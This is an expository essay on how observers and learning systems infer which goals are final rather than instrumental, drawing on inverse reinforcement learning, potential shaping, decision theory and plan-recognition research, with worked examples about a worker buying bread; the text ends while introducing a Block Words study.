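# Whether behaviour or the learner's assumptions decide which goals are final

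## What a final goal is and how a learner infers one

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something the agent wants because it leads to something else the agent wants. Writers on artificial intelligence often say "terminal goal" where philosophers say "final goal". People usually feel that they can say what they are doing something for, but this is harder for an observer to work out from their behaviour alone. Psychologists, economists and machine-learning researchers have all run into this difficulty when trying to infer what people want from what they do.

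In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe an AI assistant that learns what Alice likes by watching her choices. Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them only because she believes they are healthier. Her choice is the same in both cases, but the best way to help her is different. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if she enjoys them, and look for a healthier kind of ice cream if she eats them only for her health. Marklund and colleagues prove that in some environments even slightly confusing means with ends ruins the outcome.

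### What the terms cover

A final goal is something a person wants for its own sake. It need not come last in time. Someone who runs for the love of running and then takes a shower has reached her final goal before she turns on the water. It need not be urgent either, and an instrumental goal, such as getting to a hospital, can take priority over everything else for an hour. Nor does it have to be good, since people can want terrible things for their own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) uses much the same words, "in itself" and "for its own sake", to discuss what is good rather than what somebody wants.

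A goal can be both final and instrumental. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well, partly for the child's sake and partly because he would lose sleep if the child were doing badly. So an observer who discovers that a goal serves a further purpose can't conclude from this that the goal isn't final. Most people who call a goal "instrumental" mean that it is merely instrumental, and that the agent would drop it if it stopped serving a further purpose.

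The same article describes a relation that is easy to mistake for that of means to end. Someone who wants to be tolerant may hold back from yelling at a drunk outside the window. Her silence is a way of being tolerant, not a means to being tolerant later. So when someone answers "why do you want that?", they may be giving the end that the thing they want is a means to, or only something more general that it is an example of.

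### A worker, some money and a loaf of bread

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can act to collect as much numerical reward as possible. It supplies terms for describing final goals and how a learner infers them, and a small example is enough to introduce these terms.

A worker starts the day with no money. She can work, which earns her a day's wages, or rest, which leaves her with none. Once she has money, she can buy bread or keep the money. The example ends when she has bread. Her possible situations (no money, money, bread) are the states, and what she can do in each is an action. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, such as "with no money, work nine days in ten; with money, always buy".

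A reward function assigns a number to each state or step to represent how much the agent wants it for its own sake. Suppose bread is the worker's only final goal. Then buying bread has a reward of 10 and every other step has a reward of 0. She also prefers rewards sooner, which the model represents with a discount factor of 0.9, meaning that a reward that comes one step later counts nine tenths as much.

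The value of a state is the total discounted reward she can expect from that state onward. The action value is the same total if she takes a particular action first and plans well afterwards. It equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. When she has money, buying is worth 10. Keeping the money brings no reward today and at best a purchase tomorrow, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The value of having money is the higher of the two, 10. Before she has money, working brings no immediate reward but leads to money, so it is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. Resting delays that by one step, so it is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

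Money is therefore an instrumental goal, because it has a value of 10 but a reward of 0. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example from chess. A player may capture the opponent's queen whenever she gets the chance, but a learner should still conclude that the player's only goal is to win.

The trouble for an observer is that an action value is a sum. The worker's choices depend on reward now plus value later, and very different splits can give the same total. Suppose instead that what she likes is payday itself, with a reward of 9 for earning her wages and none for bread. Or suppose that she likes both, with 4.5 for the wages and 5 for the bread. The action values come out like this:

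| Action | Bread is final | Being paid is final | Both are final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work (no money) | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Rest (no money) | 8.1 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Buy bread (money) | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Keep the money (money) | 9 | 0 | 4.5 |

The first two rows are the same in every column, so someone who watches the worker only while she has no money learns nothing about which column is right.

### Working backwards from action to goal

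Planning runs from goals to actions. Inverse planning runs the other way and asks which goals would have made the observed actions sensible. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed it as an account of how people understand each other, and wrote it as an application of Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

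The prior is the probability that the observer gives each goal before seeing any behaviour. The likelihood is how probable the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal. Multiplying the two, and rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each goal after seeing the behaviour. When the observer is inferring a whole reward function, researchers call the task inverse reinforcement learning.

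The likelihood comes from a planner, a model of how an agent turns a reward function into a policy. Baker and colleagues assume an agent that usually takes the better action. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × action value), so it almost always takes the best action when β is large and acts nearly at random when β is near zero.

This example uses β = 1 and only two of the columns, bread and being paid, with even odds between them. The worker goes to work, which has a probability of 71% under both hypotheses, so the odds stay even. They would stay even after a thousand such mornings. Then she buys bread. The probability of this is 73% under the bread hypothesis and 50% under the other, which gives her no reason to prefer buying to keeping the money. The posterior for bread rises to 59%, and ten purchases in ten separate runs of the story would bring it to about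 98%.

In this setup, then, behaviour gives the learner some evidence about which goal is final. That evidence disappears if the learner may also consider a reward of −1 for each day the worker keeps her money. Through what is called potential shaping, the payday hypothesis then predicts exactly the same choices as the bread hypothesis, so the learner cannot use the ten purchases to distinguish them.

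### What the learner brings

Baker and colleagues call the inverse problem ill-posed because the observations alone do not determine a single answer. The learner has to add assumptions, which in the example were a list of states, a class of reward functions, a planner and a prior. The states, reward class and planner together make up its hypothesis space, which is everything it can consider.

The learner's list of states ends at bread. If the worker is buying the loaf for a hungry child, the learner has no state for "the child has eaten" and so cannot assign the reward to it. It will infer, quite confidently, that bread is a final goal, because bread is the last state on its list. Alice's case also depends on which states are listed. On the reading where she likes vegetables, Marklund and colleagues count eating them as an end in itself, but someone who thinks that people want only pleasure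 for its own sake would add a state for enjoyment and count eating vegetables as a means on both readings.

The reward class is the set of reward functions that the learner allows. A class that allows only one rewarded step rules out the column where the worker wants both money and bread, whatever she does. A class that excludes the −1 for keeping money preserves the evidence from her purchases. The learner assumes both restrictions rather than inferring them from her behaviour.

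The inference also depends on the planner the learner assumes. Starting from the same even odds, a single purchase raises the probability of bread to 51% if β is 0.1 and to 67% if the worker never slips. Assumed noise can also account for behaviour that a wider range of goals would explain. In the simplest model that Baker and colleagues tested, an agent has a single, unchanging goal, so the model can explain a detour only as noise. Their model with subgoals can also explain it as an errand.

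A person's mistaken beliefs are also part of the planner, and they can lead a learner to mistake a means for a final goal. Marklund and Van Roy imagine a person directing a robot on a grid towards treasure. The person prefers the path to the left because they wrongly think the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would come back on the right, close to the treasure. A learner that knows the grid has an edge, and assumes the person knows this too, may conclude that the person wants something on the left-hand side.

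The inference also depends on the prior. If the learner initially gives bread a one-in-five chance of being the worker's final goal, a single purchase (at β = 1) raises that to about 27%, compared with 59% from even odds. Baker and colleagues say their prior "sets up a hypothesis space of goals", so it both lists the candidates and weights them. With enough evidence, the learner can come to favour a goal with a low prior if the rival goals predict different behaviour, but it cannot infer a goal that is missing from the list.

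### Two senses of "settled"

Asking what settles whether a goal is final can mean asking what makes it true that the worker wants bread for its own sake, or asking what would let an observer know this. The philosopher David Lewis distinguishes these questions in *Radical Interpretation* (1974). He imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, down to the charges of his particles, but does not yet know what Karl believes, desires or means. Lewis uses this interpreter only to dramatise the problem. He is asking "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could find out what Karl desires.

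A theory can answer one of these questions without answering the other. Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups as functionalists, hold that a desire is an inner state that plays enough of the right causal roles. A functionalist can say that the worker's desire for money is instrumental because it arose from her desire for bread and her reasoning that money buys bread. This explains what makes the desire instrumental, but it doesn't guarantee that an observer could tell, since the reasoning might not show in her behaviour.

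*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, shows that one agent's policy in one environment does not constrain the value function, so for any value function one chooses, some reward function fits the policy. The paper also shows that the policies of two agents who share a reward function determine it up to an added constant if their discount factors or environments differ enough. The proof assumes that a reward function exists and that the observer knows how the agents plan. The theorem does not address what it would mean for a living person to have one reward function rather than another.

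The two questions become hard to separate when several readings fit all the evidence anyone could produce. One response is that one of the readings is correct but we can't tell which, and another is that there is nothing further to know. According to *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, both Lewis and Donald Davidson, the other main source of this tradition, lean towards the second response, Davidson more freely. Lewis would accept it for something like the confused desires of a compulsive thief, but would otherwise suspect that we had missed a constraint. The article itself takes the stricter view that the method has failed if a person's attitudes are in fact definite and it can't single them out.

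There are four main views about what determines which goals are final. The first is that the learner's hypothesis space does. Whichever goal a learner names as final, the learner's own states and reward class put it at the top, and a richer set of assumptions could have made the same goal a means to something else. Others think that enough behaviour can settle the question. They argue that the ambiguity comes from narrow data, and that an agent who acts in varied circumstances will show which things she still wants when they no longer lead to anything else. On Lewis's and Davidson's approach, a person's final goals are the ones she would be given by the best interpretation under the shared principles that people use to make sense of one another. Finally, some philosophers hold that facts about the agent determine her final goals, such as how one desire arose from another, whether or not an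 observer could ever infer those facts from her behaviour.

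## The argument that any final goal could serve a further one

The case for saying that the learner's hypothesis space decides which goals are final rests on four premises.

1. An agent's behaviour gives a learner information about her goals only through her action values.
2. For any reward function, there is a larger model that predicts the same behaviour and in which the goal it rewards is only a means to something else.
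3. A learner can also move reward down from the end of a plan onto the steps that lead there, again without changing the behaviour it predicts.
4. When two hypotheses predict the data equally well, the data leave the odds between them where the prior put them.

If all four are true, the learner's list of states, reward class and prior single out the agent's final goal, which watching her for longer will never do. This conclusion is about what a learner can infer, so it leaves open whether the worker in the bread example wants bread for its own sake.

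To illustrate the premises, suppose the same worker's only final goal is bread, with a reward of 10, a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 1. She then goes to work 71% of the time when she has no money and buys bread 73% of the time when she has some. Any rival account of what she wants has to reproduce those two percentages.

### Moving the goal up

Suppose the worker buys bread only because she wants to share a dinner. The learner adds a state for the dinner, gives it a reward of 11.11, and removes the reward for bread. Dinner comes one step after the purchase, so buying bread is worth 0.9 × 11.11 = 10, as before. The values of keeping the money (9), working (9) and resting (8.1) also stay the same. Every choice up to the purchase therefore keeps the same probability, even though bread still has value but no longer has a reward of its own.

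The learner can do this again. Perhaps the dinner is for the sake of a friendship, which comes one step later and has a reward of 12.35, and the friendship is for the sake of something else, which has a reward of 13.72. The reward has to grow by a ninth with each step to make up for the discounting, so an end twenty steps beyond the bread would need a reward of about 82. A limit on the size of rewards therefore also limits how remote the final goal can be. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) require every state's reward to lie between a minimum and a maximum. If the maximum were 50, and β stayed at 1 so that the learner couldn't shrink all the rewards, the worker's final goal could come at most fifteen steps after the bread.

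A similar construction works for any reward function, including one that rewards several things along the way. The larger model gives each reward one step late and divides it by the discount factor to compensate for the delay, so everything that used to have a reward now has a rewarded consequence instead. The model's states have to record the reward still due from the previous step. The agent receives this reward whatever it does next, so the reward adds the same amount to the value of every action and can't change the agent's choice.

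Modellers do something related when they add auxiliary states to a model for convenience. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that this can usually turn a model with rewards on whole steps into an equivalent one with rewards only on states. They warn that the equivalence may not hold when the model describes a source of data, because the learner may have no data about the added states. Likewise, the learner has no data about the dinner if it only ever watches the worker at her job and at the bakery.

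### Savage's small worlds

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage made a similar point about decisions. In his theory, an act assigns a consequence to each possible state of the world. "She has bread" could be a consequence in a small decision problem about how to spend some money. In a larger problem, getting bread is itself an act, and its consequences depend on whether her friends come to dinner. If a shared dinner is worth 20 to her, eating alone is worth nothing, and there is an even chance that her friends will come, then bread is worth 10. In the small problem, that 10 looks like the value of the bread itself.

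Savage called the restricted problem a small world and the full one a grand world. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, notes that Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply his theory outside a small world. Savage was mainly concerned with the limits of Bayesian decision theory, which needs an agent who can list the relevant states and consequences. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* compares a maker of tin cans, who can be sure that no other design uses less tin, with an aircraft manufacturer designing a flight control system, who faces too much uncertainty to be sure of anything similar.

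Savage's distinction is broader than premise 2. A larger world may only describe the same consequence in more detail, such as whether the bread is fresh or stale. Fresh bread is a kind of bread, and bread isn't a means to it. Premise 2 requires the larger model to contain something that bread leads to.

### Moving the reward down

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced potential shaping in 1999. It begins with a function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential. It then changes the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′ as follows, where γ is the discount factor:

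R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In other words, the agent gains the discounted potential of the state she enters and loses the potential of the state she leaves. Set the potential of having money to 10 and the other two potentials to 0. The worker's rewards become:

- earning wages: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9
- keeping the money: 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1
- buying bread: 10 + 0 − 10 = 0

This version of the worker likes payday, dislikes having unspent money and gets nothing from bread. Once she has money, buying bread is worth 0 and keeping the money is worth −1, compared with 10 and 9 originally. The difference is 1 in both cases, so she still buys 73% of the time.

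The trick works because whatever the agent gains from a state's potential on entering it, she loses on leaving. Suppose the worker earns her wages, keeps them for a day and then buys bread. Her discounted total is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 under the original rewards and 9 − 0.9 = 8.1 under the new ones. A run of T steps changes the total by γ^T times the potential of the last state, minus the potential of the first. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, point out that the last state's term vanishes in a run that never ends, as long as the potentials are bounded. The remaining term depends only on where the agent starts, which she doesn't choose, so it changes every plan's total by the same amount and the best plan stays the best. They compare this to a physical force field in which the energy needed for a journey depends only on where it starts and ends.

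Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a shaping term to a reward function never changes which policies are best, however the environment responds to the agent's actions. They also proved that shaping terms are the only terms one can add to every reward function with that guarantee. Jenner and colleagues prove that this second result holds even when the learner already knows that some transitions are impossible, provided that the agent could have some control over where she goes next.

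The second half of the theorem shows that premise 3 limits where a learner can place reward. In the worker's case, if resting has a reward of 0 and buying bread has a reward of b, then earning wages must have a reward of 9 − 0.9b, and each day of keeping the money must have a reward of 0.1b − 1. At b = 10, the worker wants only bread, and at b = 0, she likes payday. At b = 5, she gets 4.5 from being paid and 5 from bread, and loses 0.5 for each day she keeps her money. At b = 20, she hates her job (−9), enjoys having money (1 a day) and loves bread (20). All of these workers go to work 71% of the time and buy bread 73% of the time.

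Shaping can also move the goal up, from bread to the dinner. Skalse and colleagues define shaping so that terminal states, the states that end a sequence, have a potential of 0. Shaping therefore can't move the reward past bread while bread is the last state. Once the learner has added the dinner, bread is no longer terminal and can have a potential of −11.11. The reward for buying bread becomes 10 − 10 = 0, and the reward for the dinner becomes 11.11. So premise 2 differs from premise 3 only in that the learner has to add a state first.

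### How the reward class changes the answer

Amin and Singh use a narrower class, in which reward depends only on the state the agent arrives in. This rules out the worker who likes payday. She arrives at the same state whether she has just earned her wages or has kept them for another day, so the learner can't give a reward of 9 to one step and −1 to the other.

In this class, with the reward for having no money fixed at 0 and the reward for bread at 10, her choices limit m, the reward for arriving at money. Buying bread today is worth 10, and keeping the money today and buying bread tomorrow is worth m + 9. If m were more than 1, a worker who planned perfectly would keep the money today and every day after. She buys bread, so m is at most 1. If the learner also knows that β = 1, it can work out m exactly from the 73%. The gap in value between buying and keeping is 1 − m, and only m = 0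 gives that percentage.

The worker's behaviour hasn't changed. A learner that allows rewards on steps can't determine from it whether she is working for bread or for payday, while a learner that allows rewards only on states infers that she wants bread.

But that conclusion depends on fixing the reward for having no money at 0. Skalse and colleagues note that restricting rewards to states usually limits shaping without eliminating it. The learner could give the worker a reward of 0 for bread and −1 whenever she ends a step without it, whether or not she has money. This is also potential shaping, with a potential of 10 for both states that come before bread. On this account she wants to stop being without bread, perhaps because she is hungry, rather than wanting bread for its own sake.

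| Step | Bread is final | Dinner is final | Payday is final | Being without bread is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 0 | 0 | 9 | −1 |
| Rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Keep the money | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Buy bread | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share dinner | not in the model | 11.11 | not in the model | not in the model |
| Chance of working | 71% | 71% | 71% | 71% |
| Chance of buying | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

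Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for agents who plan with a particular kind of randomness, in both finite and continuous environments. If the environment stays the same, an agent's behaviour identifies her reward function only up to potential shaping and changes to cases that never occur. They then consider rewards that are weighted sums of features chosen by the modeller. Behaviour leaves open just those changes to the weights that amount to potential shaping, apart from changes to cases that never occur.

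The same test applies to the worker. If the features are "earned wages" and "bought bread", no combination of them is potential shaping, so her choices fix both weights, at 0 for wages and 10 for bread. If the modeller adds "kept the money" as a third feature, her choices again fit the whole range of workers from b = 0 to b = 20 and beyond. More data won't help the learner with three features narrow that range, and the learner with two is confident only because a feature was left out.

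### Evidence other than choices

Premise 1 is the easiest to doubt, because the learner could ask the worker what she wants the bread for. How much this would help depends on what the learner asks.

Skalse and colleagues study learners that show people two stretches of behaviour and ask which is better. If both stretches are complete histories from the agent's starting point, the answers can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only by a form of potential shaping. The worker might compare buying bread as soon as she has money with waiting a day first. The total rewards are 9 and 8.1 respectively, whether bread or payday is the final goal, so she would give the same answer in either case.

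It is different if the learner can ask about any fragment, including a single step compared with nothing at all. In that case, the answers determine the reward for every step that can occur. If P is the probability that the person prefers the step to nothing, then:

reward = (1/β) × log(P / (1 − P))

Suppose the worker chooses between being paid, with nothing else happening, and nothing happening at all. If only bread is final, being paid has a reward of 0 and she should pick it half the time. If payday is final, the reward is 9 and she should pick it 99.99% of the time. This choice distinguishes the two possibilities, which her ordinary choices did not, so premise 1 is false if "behaviour" means everything a learner could observe.

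The result assumes unlimited data and one exact form of noise, in which people make more mistakes when two options are close in value. Without that form of noise, the answers might not reveal the size of a reward. The result also assumes that the worker judges each fragment only by what happens inside it. But someone who imagines receiving a day's wages will probably think about what she could buy with them. If she does, she will choose the wages nearly every time, even though she wants them only for bread, and the learner will record money as a final goal. The learner could ask her to imagine money that she can never spend, but it would then be assuming, without having observed it, that she understood the question that way.

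The learner also cannot ask about steps that are not on its list. If the list ends at bread and the worker says that she would much rather have bread than nothing, her answer may already include the value of the dinner she wants the bread for.

Physiology could in principle help in another way, if some bodily measurement tracked the action values themselves. Choices depend on the differences between action values in a state, while potential shaping changes their overall level, which such a measurement would reveal. Skalse and colleagues show that action values determine the average reward for each action, which is the action's value minus the discounted value of whatever comes next. For keeping the money, this gives 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0, and for buying bread it gives 10 − 0 = 10. The measurement would show that the worker wants bread and not payday. If researchers took the measurement while she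 was carrying the bread home, it could also distinguish bread from dinner, because a worker who is looking forward to dinner still has something of value ahead of her. The researchers would first need some reason to think they were measuring action values rather than, say, rewards.

Even a complete set of action values doesn't determine every reward when an action's results depend on chance. Suppose the bakery has bread on half of the worker's visits. A reward of 10 for finding bread and 0 for finding an empty shelf has the same average as 0 for bread and 10 for an empty shelf. A learner given only her action values couldn't tell whether she wanted bread or an empty shelf.

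Watching the worker as a newcomer may not reveal whether she wants money only because it buys bread. If she does, she should have to discover that it buys bread, unless she arrives expecting it. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that receives none but starts with action values that match the potential. The two make the same updates throughout learning, and under a broad range of policies an observer can't tell them apart. So a newcomer who likes payday can behave just like one who wants only bread but arrives already expecting money to be worth 10.

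Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of evidence leaves less ambiguity than either does alone, as long as each resolves something that the other doesn't. They add that most of the sources they studied seem to leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment. Another way to decide between the possible goals is to change the environment, for example by giving the worker free bread.

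A defender of the argument could weaken premise 1 to say that any evidence bears on goals only through the learner's model of how goals produce that evidence. This weaker premise is hard to deny, but it no longer guarantees that the bread hypothesis and its rivals fit the evidence equally well. The defender would have to show that they predict the same observations for every kind of evidence, including speech and physiology.

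### Simplicity and the prior

Premise 4 follows from Bayes' rule. An observation doesn't change the odds between two hypotheses that predict it equally well, which is why watching the worker set off each morning didn't change the odds between bread and payday as the final goal.

One reply is that the learner should prefer the shorter chain. The dinner hypothesis adds a state but predicts nothing new at the bakery. The payday hypothesis needs two rewards, 9 and −1, that fit together exactly. Of the workers with different values of b, only the one with b = 10 has rewards with only one nonzero value. A learner that expects most rewards to be 0 will therefore choose the bread hypothesis, and might be very confident in it.

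This may well be a good way to choose, but it doesn't refute the argument. A preference for simple reward functions is a prior, and in the argument, the prior is already one of the things that settle the answer. Much of the field works this way. Amin and Singh describe earlier methods as largely heuristics for preferring some rewards over others that explain the behaviour equally well. Jenner and colleagues offer a rule for picking one reward function from each group whose members differ only by potential shaping. Their rule is useful for comparing reward functions, but it gives no evidence about which reward function in a group is the agent's.

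Which hypothesis is simplest also depends on how the learner represents rewards. A reward of 10 for bread takes one number to describe, and so does a penalty of 1 for every step without bread. The first is simpler for a learner that lists rewards step by step, because the second needs separate entries for working, resting and keeping the money. The two are equally simple for a learner that sorts states by whether the worker has bread. Simplicity helps even less when the learner also has to infer how the agent plans.

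A preference for short chains can also give the wrong answer. Someone might watch a man buy a train ticket every morning without ever seeing the train. The shortest explanation is that he wants tickets, but anyone who knows what tickets are for would give "he wants to get somewhere" a much higher prior than "he likes tickets". The learner needs such background knowledge as well as a preference for simplicity, and the two can favour different explanations.

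### A possible end and a likely one

The premises show that a further end is always possible, but they give no reason to think that one is likely. If a learner starts out 95% sure that the worker wants bread for its own sake and 5% sure that she wants it for the dinner, premise 4 implies that it should still be 95% sure of the first after watching her. A sceptic who says that this confidence is unjustified is objecting to the learner's prior, and has to explain what is wrong with that prior.

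The prior can settle the answer without making it arbitrary, because the learner may have good reasons for its prior. Perhaps it has talked to many people who buy bread about why they buy it. Its prior contains real information about final goals if it knows what those people said, or what they did when circumstances changed. If it knows only how they chose in similar circumstances, its prior has the same problem as its observations of the worker.

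The learner can test the sceptic's claim only if it names a particular further end. If the sceptic proposes that the worker wants bread in order to share a dinner, the learner can add that goal to its list, and seeing her eat alone every night would make it less likely. But if the sceptic proposes only that she wants something further, nothing the learner sees could count against the claim, because it implies nothing about what she will do once she has bread.

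Even if bread served a further end, it could still be a final goal, since a goal can be both final and instrumental. A reward of 5 for bread and 5.56 for the dinner also gives buying a value of about 10 (5 + 0.9 × 5.56), so she again behaves the same way before she has the bread.

The argument also doesn't show that the worker could have no final goal. Each larger model moves the reward but still has one. Without it, all of the worker's action values would be 0, and she would buy bread half of the time instead of 73%. The reward also can't be delayed forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, it would have to grow without limit as it moved further into the future to have the same effect on what she does today, so a learner that puts any ceiling on rewards has to stop the chain at some point. Aristotle also argued that the chain must end, for different reasons. In this model, the worker's choices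 show that she wants something for its own sake, but they don't show what it is.

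## How goal-recognition models choose their top level

Anyone who builds a program to infer goals has to choose where the chain of purposes stops and write that choice down before the program can run. Readers can therefore look up the stopping point and see where it came from.

### Kautz's End events

Kautz (1991), in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition and its Implementation*, studies how an observer can work out someone's overall plan from scattered reports of her actions. He assumes that she carries out her plans correctly and that the observer knows every plan she might have. The observer's knowledge is an event hierarchy, a set of logical statements about types of events. Some statements say that one type is a kind of another (making pesto is a kind of making sauce), and others list the steps in a type of event (making a pasta dish includes making noodles, making a sauce and boiling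 the noodles). One type, called End, covers all events that are not steps in any larger event. Recognising a plan means finding the End events that account for the reports.

His smallest example has four kinds of End event:

- hiking, which includes going to the woods
- hunting, which includes getting a gun and going to the woods
- robbing a bank, which includes getting a gun and going to the bank
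- cashing a cheque, which includes going to the bank

Suppose the observer learns that a woman has got a gun. The hierarchy implies that hunters and bank robbers get guns, but not that people who get guns are hunters or bank robbers. So the observer can't yet conclude that she is either, or even that she has a plan.

Kautz therefore adds what he calls a closed-world assumption. The observer takes the hierarchy to be complete, so any event that isn't an End event must be a step in one of the larger events on the list. For guns, this gives:

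x is an event of getting a gun → x is a step in some hunt, or x is a step in some bank robbery

Now the observer can deduce that the woman is either going hunting or robbing a bank.

Next, the observer learns that she has gone to the bank. By the same reasoning, she is either robbing it or cashing a cheque. Both conclusions would still hold if she were going hunting and also cashing a cheque. To rule this out, Kautz assumes that there are as few End events as the reports permit. A single robbery would explain both reports, so the observer concludes that she is robbing the bank. (The proof also needs the assumption that no event is both a hunt and a robbery.) If the observer already knows that she isn't robbing the bank, one End event is no longer enough, so she must be going hunting and cashing a cheque.

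Kautz wanted to state every assumption so that the conclusions would follow by ordinary deduction. This also makes it easy to see what would change them. If a designer adds a new End event, paying off a debt, and makes robbing a bank a step in it, the observer deduces from the same two reports of what the woman did that she is paying off a debt and that the robbery is only a means.

Kautz also stipulates that no kind of End event can be a step in anything else. This rules out goals that are both final and instrumental, such as the father's wish for his child to do well. A designer would have to invent a separate type of event to represent a man who hunts partly for fun and partly for food.

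An End event isn't quite the same as a final goal, though. Kautz's cooking example has two main kinds of End event, preparing a meal and washing dishes, and few people wash dishes for the sake of it. Kautz (1987) also suggests in *A Formal Theory of Plan Recognition* that any observed action could count as an Error, which would be an End event too. But someone who walks to the bank by mistake didn't want to walk there for its own sake. An End event is where the observer stops explaining, and Kautz acknowledges that his framework doesn't explicitly represent what the agent wants or believes.

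Kautz also had doubts about where explanation should stop. In a footnote to the 1991 chapter, he warns that the idea of an End event "may be problematic in general". At the end of the chapter, he explains that he used End events to determine when "nothing more" needs explaining. He adds that it may be difficult to define a set of them, that "stay alive" is perhaps the only one, and that context must ultimately help determine how far an explanation should go.

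Making "stay alive" the only End event would cause trouble for the bank example. If one stretch of staying alive could include either a robbery or a hunting trip and a cashed cheque, one End event would cover both reports whether or not the woman was robbing the bank. Counting End events would no longer favour robbery, and the observer would lose the most useful conclusion in the example. So a designer has a good reason to put End lower down, at the level of robberies and hunting trips, but that reason depends on what an observer such as a bank guard needs to know. A biographer might care more about the woman's debt than about the robbery.

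### Aliens in mazes

Baker and colleagues use probabilities instead of deduction, and they tested their models against human judgements. In their mazes, each move costs the agent a little, and so does standing still, until it reaches its goal. After that, the costs cease. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007), in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, an earlier version of the work, call the goal state "absorbing", meaning that the agent stays there once it arrives. In these models, then, reaching the goal leaves the agent with no reason to do anything else. (The rewards follow the same pattern as those of the worker who dislikes being without bread.)

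The 2009 paper compares three models that differ in the goals they allow, along with a simple rule of thumb:

- In the fixed-goal model, the agent heads for one place until it gets there.
- In the changing-goal model, it may switch to a different goal after any move.
- In the subgoal model, it may have to pass through another place on the way to its final goal.
- The rule of thumb looks only at the latest move and guesses that the agent wants whatever it has just moved towards.

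In the first experiment, 16 people watched 99 short animations of a dot moving around a grid. The experimenters told them that the dots were intelligent aliens, each heading for a goal. The grid had three possible goals, marked A, B and C, and a wall that sometimes had a gap in it. Each animation paused partway through, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

When the wall was solid, an alien going round it might have been heading for either A or B. When the wall had a gap on the shorter route to B, people who saw the alien go round anyway thought B less likely, but they quickly changed their minds if it then turned towards B. The changing-goal model reproduces this by inferring that the alien has switched goals. The fixed-goal model can only account for the route as noise. It fitted people's ratings best with β at 0.5, which makes the alien very error-prone, while the changing-goal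 model fitted best with β at 2.

In the second experiment, 16 new people saw the whole path first, then rated which goal the alien had in mind at some earlier point. Models in which the final goal never changes must predict the same ratings for every point on a path, but people's ratings varied.

In the third experiment, 23 people saw up to four paths taken by the same alien, from different starting points but all ending at the same marked goal. They then judged whether it would take a direct route from a new starting point or one that passed through a suspected subgoal. People expected the indirect route if the alien had repeatedly gone out of its way to visit the same place, especially if the detours were long, but not if it had only been going round a wall.

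The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's judgements, where 1 is a perfect match. Baker and colleagues calculated these figures in a way that guards against favouring a model just because it is more flexible.

| Experiment | Fixed goal | Changing goal | Subgoal | Latest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal during the path | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal at an earlier point | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
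| Predicting a new path | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

The changing-goal model did badly in the third experiment because it treats a detour as a change of goal, and so predicts more changes at random places. No model was best in every experiment, and Baker and colleagues suspected that people assume whichever kind of goal suits the behaviour they see. To test this, they calculated the probability of all the paths in each experiment under each model. In every experiment, the model that gave the paths the highest probability also best matched people's judgements. In the first experiment, the changing-goal model beat the subgoal model by 9.7 in log probability. If the logarithms are natural, this would turn even odds into odds of about 16,000 to 1.

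This is good evidence that behaviour can help to choose a hypothesis space as well as a goal within one. But a "subgoal" in these models is only a place that the alien has to pass through. Baker and colleagues describe someone who stops for groceries on the way home from work. She isn't buying groceries in order to get home, and she may want them more than she wants to be home. The model treats home as her final goal because it comes last, just as the shower came last for the woman who ran for the love of running. The third experiment shows that people can tell a deliberate stop from an accidental one, but not that they can tell which place the alien wants to reach for its own sake.

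The experimenters also settled much of the top level in advance. In the first two experiments, they gave the models and the participants the same list of final goals, A, B and C. In the third, the subgoal model could place a goal on any square, but every path that people watched ended at the marked square. None of the models includes an alien that goes to A in order to do something there afterwards. A model that did could have predicted exactly the same paths as far as A, so the scores couldn't have distinguished it from a model in which A is the final goal.

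Baker and colleagues discuss a related problem. Any path fits infinitely many goals, and a model with enough subgoals can fit a path as closely as one likes. They therefore give complicated goals a lower prior, so that the learner infers a subgoal only if it explains moves that would otherwise be mistakes. This works well for stops along the way, because they can explain detours. An end beyond the last square explains no additional moves, so a learner that applies the same standard will always leave it out.

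### Guessing words from blocks

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) examines how people infer goals when there are too many to consider one by one. It uses a game called Block Words, in which an observer watches someone stack lettered blocks and tries to guess the word she is spelling. The word could be any English word of three to eight letters that the available blocks could spell, which gave between 145 and 807 candidates, depending on the blocks.

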